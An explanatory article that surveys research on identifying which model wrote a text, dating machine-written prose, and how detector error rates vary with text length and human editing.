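Nobody has published the teachers, if any, of most large commercial models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu, the Chinese maker of the GLM models, of distilling Claude, and US agencies reported in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Desai and colleagues found errors consistent with these reports, as their three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, but for none of those by K3, released that July.

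The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude. The researchers measured closeness with Burrows's Delta, using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the detectors didn't recognise texts from Kimi K3, which was new, and just named a famous lab. Guesses of that kind shouldn't follow the Delta measurements.

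The distances were also very small. When the researchers split one model's texts at random into two halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model by a big lab, while earlier releases from the same four labs were at least 0.27 away. By these counts, Kimi K3's texts were almost as close to a Claude model's as two halves of one model's texts are to each other.

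Recent models from several labs share a dense, clipped style, which might explain why Kimi K3's writing resembles Claude's. After the researchers removed the effect of six measures of density, Kimi K3 was still closest to a Claude model, but about half of its shift towards Claude had disappeared.

There is good evidence that Kimi K3 writes like Claude, but weaker evidence that distillation is the reason. The timing supports Anthropic's account, since Anthropic reports that Moonshot ran a campaign to collect Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, just before K3 came out. But Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and readers can't tell from style alone how a model acquired it. A model could also pick up some of Claude's habits by accident if its lab trained it on web pages that people had written with Claude.

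### What a short list of candidates does

Both studies tested Kimi K2.6, the release before K3. ATLAS, choosing among GPT, Claude and Gemini, attributed 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 14.8% to GPT. Fable 5.2, which had no list of candidates, named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 77.3% of the texts it was given. Someone who saw only the ATLAS result might conclude that Kimi K2.6 is a copy of Claude, or even that Claude wrote the texts.

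The comparison isn't controlled, because the texts and methods differed. Fable 5.2 had longer passages and was unusually good at this task. Opus 5.5 named Moonshot for only 29.3% of the same texts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 8.0%. But ATLAS couldn't give the right answer, because Moonshot wasn't on its list. The 85.2% share means that Claude was the closest of three families, but it doesn't show whether a fourth would have been closer. Ko and colleagues are careful to call this resemblance. Delta has the same limitation.

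DeepSeek is a second example. The three Copyleaks classifiers attributed most of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI, which Bitton and colleagues took as a sign of strong stylistic similarity. But when Sun and colleagues tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, a classifier distinguished V3's answers from GPT-4o's with 97.2% accuracy. This was the lowest accuracy for any pair of the five chat models, so the two may well be similar, but they were still easy to tell apart once the classifier had samples of both.

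A longer list of candidate models helps only if it includes the right one, and new models keep appearing. Although Fable 5.2 had no written list, it could name only labs and models it had learned about in training, so it had many candidates but none newer than its training data.

For the distillation tests, Ko and colleagues also let ATLAS reject all three candidates. It rejected a text if none of the three family versions predicted it better than the unmodified language model did. This rule rejected 68.2% of the texts by Falcon3 and 74.6% of those by Granite 3.0, two small models with no reported link to the three families, but 0.1% of those by Kimi K2.6, whose maker wasn't among the candidates either. Falcon3 and Granite both date from 2024, so the rule may partly have been separating older styles from newer ones. It also rejected 30.2% of the texts by one of the known students of GPT,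 a higher rate than for Kimi, even though the student had learned from a candidate.

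## Dating a machine-written text

A lab can change its model's style from one release to the next, which is why ATLAS lost about 15 points of accuracy on later versions. In principle, the same changes could help date a text. Someone might want to know only whether a text is older than the chat models, for instance to build a collection that is certainly human, or they might want to know which version wrote it, or at least which year's models.

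Plato scholars had almost no dialogues of known date to test their methods on. Researchers dating machine-written text can generate as many test texts as they like with a known model version, and labs announce their release dates. Identifying the version also gives the earliest date a text could have been written, since the public can't use a model before its release. The latest date is much harder to narrow down. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide that volunteer editors maintain, says ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o from May 2024 to August 2025. Even if a method identified GPT-4o perfectly, it would leave a window of fifteen months, and an open-weight model stays usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

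Scholars who ranked the dialogues also assumed that Plato's style drifted steadily in one direction. A model's style can stay the same from its release until the lab replaces it, then change abruptly because the next version was trained differently. These changes need not follow a trend, and many versions are in use at once. Of the 72 models that Desai and colleagues tested as detectors of machine prose, nine came out in September 2026.

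The Delta measurements include a sideways jump. In news and opinion pieces, MiniMax's M2.5, from February 2026, wrote most like Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its successor M3, from 1 June, wrote most like GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July. Anyone who dated M3's texts by their nearest neighbour would conclude that none was written before 9 July.

### Words that rose suddenly

Much of the evidence on writing before and after ChatGPT comes from scientific abstracts, which exist in huge numbers and carry dates. Kobak and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared the share of 2024 abstracts containing a given word (p) with the share they would have expected from earlier years (q). They used two measures:

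δ = p − q and r = p / q

The gap δ between a word's observed and expected frequency is more useful for common words, and the ratio r of the two is more useful for rare ones. Suppose a word is expected in 30% of abstracts but appears in 33%. The gap is 3 percentage points, which is many abstracts, but the ratio is only 1.1. A word expected in 0.01% of abstracts that appears in 0.2% has a ratio of 20 but a gap of 0.19 points. The measured gap for the word "potential" was 4.5 points.

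A word can suddenly become more common for reasons other than machine writing. Many words became unusually common during the Covid pandemic, but nearly all were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The words that became unusually common in 2024 were nearly all style words, which authors can use whatever their subject. No event in medicine would explain that rise, which came roughly a year after ChatGPT's release.

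*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) links word choice to the model more directly, through an experiment on 10,000 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise each abstract and then write a new one from the summary, to compare human and machine wording on the same subjects. They kept a word only if its use had spiked between 2020 and 2024, the spike had no obvious explanation, and GPT-3.5 used the word significantly more than the human authors did. The resulting list included "delve" and "intricate".

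Such lists can measure how much a whole field's writing has changed. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports a set of 69 rare style words for 2025. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them was 28.5 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2022. The difference would probably be smaller on abstracts the researchers hadn't used, because they tuned the list to separate the two years as well as possible. The list is also weak evidence about any single abstract, since engineers were already using such words in 2022.

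The frequency of very common words changed too. Wikipedia cites a study which found that the use of "is" and "are" in academic writing fell by more than 10% in 2023, after years without much change. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to revise sentences from 10,000 abstracts, it also removed some of these words. Such words are closer to what stylometry usually counts, and writers are less likely to notice a change in them than a sudden fashion for "delve".

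The web shows a similar shift. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages. The table gives its counts per 10,000 words on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The middle column covers phrasing such as "not just X, but Y".

| Half-year beginning | AI-typical words | "Not X, but Y" phrasing | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
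| July 2023 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| January 2024 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| July 2024 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| January 2025 | 24.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2025 | 28.2 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| January 2026 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 11.2 |

The rate of AI-typical words nearly doubled during 2023 and has fluctuated since, so a rate of about 26 fits both early 2024 and early 2026. Em dashes did not become much more common until 2025. For a large collection, using both measures could narrow the date. Many AI-typical words with few em dashes would suggest 2023 or 2024, while many of both would suggest a later date.

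These word rates are nearly useless for dating a single page. On average, 500 words would contain 0.6 AI-typical words at the early 2023 rate and 1.3 at the early 2026 rate, and random variation between pages can easily exceed that difference.

The averages are also hard to interpret. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the post-ChatGPT pages in its July 2026 sample, so each row mixes human and machine writing. A rise could mean more machine-written pages, a change in the models' style, or a change in how people write. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew notes that these are not a random sample of the web.

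Deciding whether a single text was written before or after chat models appeared mostly means deciding whether a chat model wrote it. A model's text dates from after that point, but the style of a person's text hardly narrows the date, because people kept writing after 2022.

### What happened to "delve"

"Delve" was the best-known sign of machine writing, but it stopped being reliable. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracks word frequencies in research abstracts month by month and reports that the well-known ChatGPT words began to decline in April 2024. Less notorious words kept rising. A likely explanation is that "delve" had become a joke online by then, and researchers started deleting it or choosing another word. New models are an unlikely cause, because a change in the models would have taken longer to reach published abstracts.

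Wikipedia's guide describes a similar pattern for "delve", which was used heavily in 2023 and early 2024, less later in 2024, and then dropped sharply in 2025. As of June 2026, the guide still divided its list of AI vocabulary into three periods, each named after an OpenAI model, and warned that the boundaries between them were not exact.

The guide's list for 2023 to mid-2024 (GPT-4) has 19 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament". The list for the following year (GPT-4o) has 12, seven of which are also on the first list. The list for mid-2025 onwards (GPT-5) has only four words, "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing", all of which are on the GPT-4o list. The guide adds some phrases about media coverage for this last period, but otherwise an editor would have to recognise GPT-5 mainly by the absence of words from the earlier lists. A short text lacks most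 of those words anyway, whoever wrote it. The last period has no end date, and by June 2026 it already included GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5.

The Wikipedia guide's periods don't apply well to other kinds of writing. The guide lists "showcasing" for its two later periods but not for the first, the GPT-4 period. In the abstracts that *Human-LLM Coevolution* covers, the word peaked between January and March 2024, in the middle of that first period. An investigator who applied the guide's lists to a paper from that winter could date it too late.

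People's own habits also make text harder to date. Wikipedia cites research that had already found language models influencing speech in 2024, including in conversational podcasts. Someone who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT in 2023 may keep using it for decades, even after the models have dropped it. Other writers avoid such words for fear of being accused of using AI, and anyone who uses a model can consult the guide and remove the signs it lists. So a person may have written a new text that contains an old AI word, and a text without such words may still be machine-written but edited.

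### Older and newer models as judges

If machine writing changed a lot between releases, a detector's age should affect which texts it catches. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models. Two dated from 2023 and early 2024 (GPT-3.5 and Mixtral), five from 2024 and 2025 (including GPT-4o), and eight from 2026 (including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). The study reused 1,000 human texts that an earlier study had selected from a public benchmark, along with the earlier study's matching prompt for each text. Every model answered all 1,000 prompts, typically in 150 to 300 words, and then judged whether each of the 16,000 texts was human or machine, producing about 233,000 usable verdicts.

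| Models acting as judges | False positive rate | False negative rate: texts by 2023–early 2024 models | False negative rate: texts by 2024–25 models | False negative rate: texts by 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The age of the judging model mattered far more than the age of the text. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral labelled nearly everything human, so they misidentified fairly few human texts but detected hardly any machine-written ones. The 2024–25 averages combine models with opposite tendencies. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 missed almost every machine-written text, while GPT-4o flagged human texts comparatively often. The 2026 models did well on both measures, although they missed texts by models from their own period about twice as often as texts by older models.

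These rates help little in dating a text. Texts from the two earlier periods were about equally hard to catch, so a verdict can't separate them. A 2024–25 model is only about 1.2 times as likely to miss a 2026 machine text as an older one, so a miss is almost no evidence of date.

Yuan and colleagues found that models do not consistently detect their own writing best, so an investigator cannot rely on testing a text with successive versions of a model to find the one that wrote it. None of the 15 models scored highest on its own texts. Four were significantly better at detecting their own texts than those of other models from the same period, and three were significantly worse.

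In the comparison between periods, the oldest group has only two models, partly because labs had withdrawn many others, so its averages may not represent the period. The benchmark with the human texts came out in 2024, so the 2026 models may have been trained on some of those texts, which would make their measured false positive rate too low.

### Naming the version

The most direct way to date a text is to name the exact version that wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested this with their 34 models, and success depended on how long a model had been public. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact version for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was correct for 64% of the texts from the three older models and for one of the 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. Its overall score was 10.7%,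 which works out to roughly a quarter for the seven models released in the second half of 2025.

The older models were Qwen2.5 72B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Command A, from the Canadian lab Cohere. Fable 5.2 got the lab right for 156 of their 225 texts and the exact version for about 144, so when it got the lab right, it nearly always got the version right too. The eight Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test were among the newest, all dating from 2026. Fable 5.2 almost always identified their lab, but it got the version right for at most one of their 599 texts.

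The likely reason is that a detector learns a version's style from examples in its training data, and those take time to build up. Fable 5.2's training data ended in June 2026, so it could not have learned the styles of models released after that. But eight of the 24 models had come out between January and May, and it hardly ever named those either. Perhaps people had not yet published enough text labelled with those models' names, or the three older models may have had more distinctive styles. Testing next year's detectors on the same texts would help to decide between these explanations, because those detectors would have had more examples of the 2026 models' writing to learn from.

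When the best detectors got the version wrong, they usually identified the text as the work of an older model from the same lab, so a date based on their output will tend to be too early. Suppose a detector attributes a text to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, when Opus 5.5, from September, wrote it. The implied date is seven months too early, but it is still correct that the text dates from February or later. The result is therefore safer as an earliest date than as an estimate. This holds only if the lab is right, since a model from another lab may be newer than the one that wrote the text.

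### Dates inside the text

A year mentioned in a text is evidence about its subject, and only indirectly about when it was written. A text that accurately reports an event must have been written after it, but a model can write about 2015 at any time.

Old dates can also survive in a text that a machine has rewritten, as when a student drafts an essay in 2019 and has a model polish it in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on texts like this, in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose. It normally judged the prose correctly for 80.3% of them, but for only 35.4% when it argued from a date in the text that the text predated language models.

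The date may not have caused those mistakes. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, Opus 5.5's verdicts barely changed. Opus 5.5 may have already leaned towards "human" for other reasons and cited the date as support.

Changing the years affected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash much more. It switched 29 of its verdicts about who had thought of the ideas from human to machine, and one from machine to human. Running the unchanged documents twice had produced only eight and three such switches, respectively. Its accuracy on this question fell from 84.7% to 69.5%, so it had apparently been treating old years as a sign of a human author.

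The researchers only changed dates to later ones. Someone trying to pass off new machine text as old would put earlier years into it, and the results for 2026 don't show how well the stronger models would resist that. Trying it would take no skill, because a prompt can tell a model what date of writing to assume, as the prompts for the opinion pieces in Desai and colleagues' own collection did.

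## How error rates change with the length of the text

A stylistic habit is measured as a rate, such as uses per 1,000 words, and a short text gives a poor estimate of any rate. Suppose a word occurs on average once per 1,000 words in human prose and four times per 1,000 in a model's prose. Despite this large difference, most 100-word comments by either source will not contain the word.

If each use of the word is independent of the others, the number of uses in a text follows a Poisson distribution:

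P(k uses) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

where λ is the expected number of uses. In 100 words, λ is 0.1 for human prose and 0.4 for the model's. The chance of no uses is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, for a human text and e^(−0.4), or 67%, for a machine text. A detector that flagged every text containing the word would therefore flag 9.5% of human texts and catch only 33% of machine texts. Requiring two uses would cut the false positive rate to 0.5%, but the detector would then catch just 6% of machine texts.

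The table shows what happens in longer texts. Each cut-off is the one with the largest gap between the two percentages.

| Length in words | Expected uses, human and machine | Cut-off | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 1 or more | 9.5% | 33% | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.5 and 2 | 2 or more | 9.0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 and 4 | 3 or more | 8.0% | 76% | 0.68 |
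| 2,000 | 2 and 8 | 5 or more | 5.3% | 90% | 0.85 |

Longer texts make the two sources easier to tell apart because the difference in expected uses grows in proportion to length, while the random spread around each expected number grows only with the square root of length. A text 20 times as long separates the two sources about 4.5 times as well (√20 ≈ 4.5). Real texts are somewhat harder to tell apart because someone who has just used a word often uses it again a few lines later, so counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts.

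### Combining weak features

Detectors make up for weak features by combining many of them. Suppose human and machine texts differ on average by only 0.3 standard deviations on each feature, and scores follow a bell curve. With one feature and a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, a detector catches 9% of machine texts. If it adds up 100 independent features, the differences accumulate faster than the random variation, and the average human and machine scores end up 3 standard deviations apart. The detector then catches 91% of machine texts at the same false positive rate.

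Features that rise and fall together add much less. If every pair of features has a correlation of r, the separation in standard deviations is

separation = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

where d is the difference on one feature and k is the number of features. With a correlation of only 0.1, the separation for 100 features falls from 3 to 0.91, and the detector catches 23% of machine texts instead of 91%. The 100 features are worth about nine independent ones. Adding thousands more would never raise the separation above d/√r, which is 0.95 here.

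Measures of style are often correlated. Lexical diversity and entropy, the two most useful features in Shan and colleagues' tests, both depend on how often a text uses each word, so using the second probably adds less than its individual score suggests. Still, combining features can work well on short texts, as Przystalski and colleagues found with ten-sentence samples.

Some features of style also change with length. The simplest measure of lexical diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on texts in which this ratio averaged 0.79 for human product reviews of about 80 words, 0.62 for human news articles of about 460 words, and 0.66 for news articles by GPT-4.1. If a detector treated a high ratio as a sign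 of machine writing and its threshold was set on news articles, it would flag most short human reviews.

### The limits on any detector

A detector can't separate texts that people and models are equally likely to write, however many features it uses. The total variation distance (TV) measures this limit. It is the largest amount by which the share of machine texts a detector flags could exceed the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The last column of the first table gives the TV for a detector that can see only how often one word occurs.

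Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

By the definition of TV, the detection rate at any threshold can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

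The bound holds for any two sources of text. The pessimistic conclusion people draw from it also assumes that better models write more like people, which would reduce the total variation distance between machine and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but hard to test, because nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text. As a simplification, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text than smaller ones. This gives the assumption some support, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and five groups of tokens retain very little of a text's style.

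In *Uncertainty in Authorship*, Ganie (2025) argues that training a model on human text brings the distribution of its output closer to that of human writing, which would eventually make detection impossible. But labs also train chat models to give helpful answers, which can move their prose away from ordinary human writing.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text must be at least as large as the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate, so detector results can be used to check it. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and human writers. When the models had a short, plain prompt, Pangram caught all 297 of their passages and flagged none of the 495 human ones, so TV must be close to 1 for texts like these. When the prompt included five passages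 by a particular author and asked for the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the models' passages, which still implies little overlap between the two sources.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound looks worse than it is, because a detector often has more than one sample to work with. If all the samples come from the same source and are independent, TV for the whole set approaches 1 exponentially:

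TV for n samples ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

where C is a constant that is larger the more the two sources differ. They put the number of samples needed in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single sample. If a new model halves δ, a detector needs about four times as many samples for the same AUC.

The two results are compatible, since the first bound applies to texts of any length and TV is larger for longer ones. But the second result describes the best possible detector, which has the exact probability of each text being written by a person and by the model. No real detector has those probabilities. The result also assumes that sentences are independent, while sentences in one essay share a subject and a writer. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for related sentences, in which the number required rises as the relationship gets stronger, because related sentences add less information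 than independent ones.

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) suggests that researchers disagree about detectability mostly because they have different uses in mind. A platform investigating an account might have 500 posts to examine, while a teacher might have only one paragraph.

### How much text Delta needs

The stylometrist Maciej Eder measured how much text is needed to identify the author of a literary work. In *Does Size Matter?* (2010), the first version of this work, he drew random words from each of 63 English novels to make samples of 500 words, then 600, and so on up to 20,000, and used Burrows's Delta to identify the author of each sample. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then levelled off. It was poor for samples under 5,000 words, and Eder called the results below 3,000 "simply disastrous".

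The full study, *Does size matter?* (Eder, 2015), put the minimum text length at about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and 2,500 for Latin prose. Other classifiers and other features, such as character sequences, had different success rates but needed about the same amount of text. Continuous passages gave worse results than words drawn at random from the same book, perhaps because words cluster when a passage is all dialogue or all description. Most disputed texts are continuous passages, so the minimums for random words are optimistic.

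Two years later, Eder's *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* revised the figure downwards for many books. The study removed one novel at a time from a set of 100 English novels by 33 authors and drew 100 samples from that novel at each length. For Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many others, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never levelled off, and for Dickens's *Bleak House*, accuracy depended on how many common words Delta used. Delta never attributed Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* correctly, however long the samples were. So there is no single minimum length, and an investigator with an anonymous text can't know in advance which of these patterns it will follow.

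Eder proposed the Simpson index as a warning sign for such cases. It measures how consistently the samples from a text are attributed to one author, and it is the sum of the squares of each author's share of the samples. If all 100 samples go to one author, the index is 1, and if they split evenly between two, it is 0.5. A low value means Delta's attribution is close to a guess.

In a mailing-list exchange about a 3,000-word minimum, the stylometrist David Hoover wrote that the number "isn't magic" (*Question on sample size*, Evans and Hoover, 2018). He reported good results on samples of 500 words and fewer, though results usually weaken as samples shrink.

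Error rates depend heavily on the candidates. In one series of trials on Plato's dialogues, Delta sorted samples of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 words into groups of his works. One trial had three groups: the *Protagoras* with the *Gorgias*, two books of the *Republic*, and two books of the *Laws*. Using the 100 most common words, Delta put 95% to 100% of the 500-word samples from each text in the right group.

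Another trial paired the *Gorgias* with the *Charmides* and the *Sophist* with the ninth book of the *Laws*, and kept the two books of the *Republic*. Only 2% of the 500-word samples from the *Laws* and 18% of those from the *Sophist* went to the expected group. At 1,500 words, these figures fell to 0% and 6%. The procedure removes a text from its group before testing it, so the *Sophist* was the only text left in the expected group for samples from the *Laws*, and they were closer to the *Republic*. Longer samples reduced the random variation and made Delta more consistently wrong. The Simpson index would not have revealed the problem, because all 100 of the longest samples from the *Laws* went to the *Republic*.

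### Commercial detectors by length

Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) with an open-source one, a version of the language model RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained to recognise text by GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human passages in six genres and had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart of similar length for every passage.

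Each cell in the table shows the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, averaged over the four models.

| Genre and average length of human texts | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 80 words | 0.5%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.0% | 2.4%, 3.3% | 31%, 34% |
| Restaurant reviews, 133 words | 0.8%, 0.8% | 2.2%, 3.3% | 1.0%, 4.0% | 52%, 24% |
| Blogs, 199 words | 0.0%, 0.4% | 0.0%, 0.7% | 0.5%, 2.4% | 65%, 15% |
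| News, 460 words | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.0%, 0.8% | 78%, 10% |
| Résumés, 790 words | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 69%, 4% |
| Novels, 967 words | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.5%, 1.0% | 53%, 12% |

The commercial detectors made most of their errors on the two kinds of review, but the rows differ in more than length. The human novel excerpts came from books published before 2000, some of them old, and some excerpts had no full stops, so a detector could have recognised those from the punctuation alone.

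These rates are also a best case, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds separately for each genre, using the same texts they tested on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A user who doesn't know the right threshold may do worse. With a threshold of 0.5 for all texts, Pangram still flagged no human texts and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of each model's texts, but Originality.ai's miss rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemini to 37% for Claude Opus 4.

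The clearest evidence about length comes from passages of under 50 words, about 160 from each source, because they can be compared with longer passages in the same genre. GPTZero missed 8.2% of machine-written Amazon reviews this short, compared with 3.3% of machine-written Amazon reviews of all lengths. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short human-written reviews, compared with 0.5% of all the human-written ones. Across all the short passages, Pangram flagged about 1.2% of human texts and missed 1.7% of machine texts. The rates were 2.4% and 9.5% for GPTZero, and 38% and 24% for RoBERTa. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short, so the researchers left it out.

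Some of the groups behind the averages are very small. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that was apparently two of only nine. Some machine texts may also have been unusually easy to spot. One of the short passages that Jabarian and Imas print as an example is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which no human reviewer or journalist would have submitted.

Jabarian and Imas then capped the false positive rate and measured how much machine-written text each detector missed. With a cap of 0.5%, or about ten of the 1,992 human passages, Pangram missed 0.1% to 0.35% of each model's texts and Originality.ai missed 0.8% to 23%. GPTZero missed all of the texts, and RoBERTa missed nearly all of them.

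GPTZero failed at the 0.5% cap on false positives but missed only 0.2% to 2.9% of machine texts when the cap rose to 1%. Nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, and about 14 human passages (0.7%) scored near the top, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding the machine texts. The cap applied to all lengths together, and most of the human passages were long, so a detector could meet it overall and still exceed 0.5% on short reviews, where false positives were more common.

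### Results at different lengths

The next table sets these results beside others from tests on longer texts and on other tasks.

| Length | Method | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | Pangram | Jabarian and Imas | 1.2% of human texts, 1.7% of machine texts |
| Under 50 words | GPTZero | Jabarian and Imas | 2.4% of human texts, 9.5% of machine texts |
| 90–220 words | ATLAS, choosing among five model families | Ko and colleagues | 0.3% in familiar conditions, 25.7% on new subjects and later versions |
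| 150–300 words | Prompted models from 2026 | Yuan and colleagues | 3.6% of human texts, 6% to 13% of machine texts |
| About 240 tokens | Classifier using 3,000 frequencies | Przystalski and colleagues | 2% of Wikipedia and GPT-4 texts |
| About 500 words | Pangram, plain prompts | Epoch AI | 0% of human texts, 0% of machine texts |
| About 500 words | Pangram, imitated authors | Epoch AI | 0% of human texts, 10% of machine texts |
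| 751 words on average | Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues | 0% of human texts, 3% of machine texts |
| 15,000–20,000 characters | Nearest neighbours by 100 common words | Pawłowski and Walkowiak | 3% of all texts |

Error rates in the table don't fall steadily as the texts get longer. Genre, method and prompt can all matter more than length. Pangram did better on passages of under 50 words than the nearest-neighbour method did on stories many times longer, and ATLAS went from almost no errors to one in four with no change in length. In Epoch AI's test, where all passages were about the same length, Pangram missed 1% of imitated fiction and 25% of imitated scientific writing.

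### Joining short texts together

When one source has produced many short texts, an investigator can judge them as a set. Eder built 8,192-word samples from pieces of novels, with each piece between two and 4,096 words long, and Delta did nearly as well at every piece length. He warned that this might not hold for real short poems, which are denser than fragments of a novel.

Chakraborty and colleagues classified texts in pairs, each either all human-written or all machine-written. The AUC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 on single texts to 0.97 on pairs. This is more than pairing alone should achieve, because if the scores follow bell curves, adding the scores of two independent texts would raise an AUC of 0.73 to only about 0.81. Perhaps some passages appeared in both training and test pairs, or the classifier learned more from pairs in some other way.

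A detector that is poor at judging single comments can still identify machine accounts well by combining its results over many comments. Suppose it flags 5% of human comments and 50% of machine comments. If each account has posted ten comments and the errors are independent, 1.2% of human accounts and 95% of machine accounts will have three or more comments flagged.

But errors on one person's comments are unlikely to be independent. If a detector mistakes someone's habitual phrasing for a model's, it may flag most of what they write, and collecting more of their comments will make the false conclusion look more certain. The calculation also assumes that one source wrote all ten comments. Someone who uses a model for three and writes the other seven could get the same three flags as an account run entirely by a machine.

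## Paraphrased and human-edited text

People and models often share the work on a single text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked the model to work on text they had supplied. A student might have a model polish an essay, or might revise an essay that a model drafted. To count a detector's errors on such texts, evaluators must first decide which ones are machine-written, and that decision can change the error rate more than the choice of detector does.

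### What counts as machine-written

Researchers don't agree on a definition of machine-written text. Geng and Poibeau compare several, and the broadest covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". That would include an essay written by a person if a model corrected its spelling. Another definition covers only content that a language model generated, but it doesn't specify how much a person can change before the text no longer counts.

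In the tests described earlier, Desai and colleagues counted a human text as machine-written if a model had rewritten or polished it at all. Some of their texts came from OpAI-Bench, a 2026 benchmark whose lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words, or ten words in a 500-word essay. Pangram's developers count a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount. Labeling one of these lightly edited texts human is therefore an error under Desai and colleagues' definition but may be correct under Pangram's, so they left Pangram out of this part of the test.

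A detector's error rate on AI-polished text depends on whether that text counts as machine-written. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract and also wrote a new one from the full article. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015. That is a false negative rate of 35.6% if polished abstracts count as machine-written, or a false positive rate of 64.4% on polished abstracts if they count as the author's own writing.

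The definition can also change which detector looks better. The next table combines the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with their polished versions and the new versions that Gemini wrote.

| Polished abstracts count as | Pangram: false positive rate | Pangram: false negative rate | GPTZero: false positive rate | GPTZero: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 0% | 19% | 0% | 39% |
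| Human-written | 32% | 3% | 19% | 16% |

If polished text counts as machine-written, Pangram is clearly better than GPTZero, since it misses half as many texts and neither detector wrongly flags a human one. If polished text counts as human, Pangram wrongly flags 32% of the human texts and GPTZero 19%. A different threshold would hardly help, since raising Pangram's from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of polished 2023–2025 abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%.

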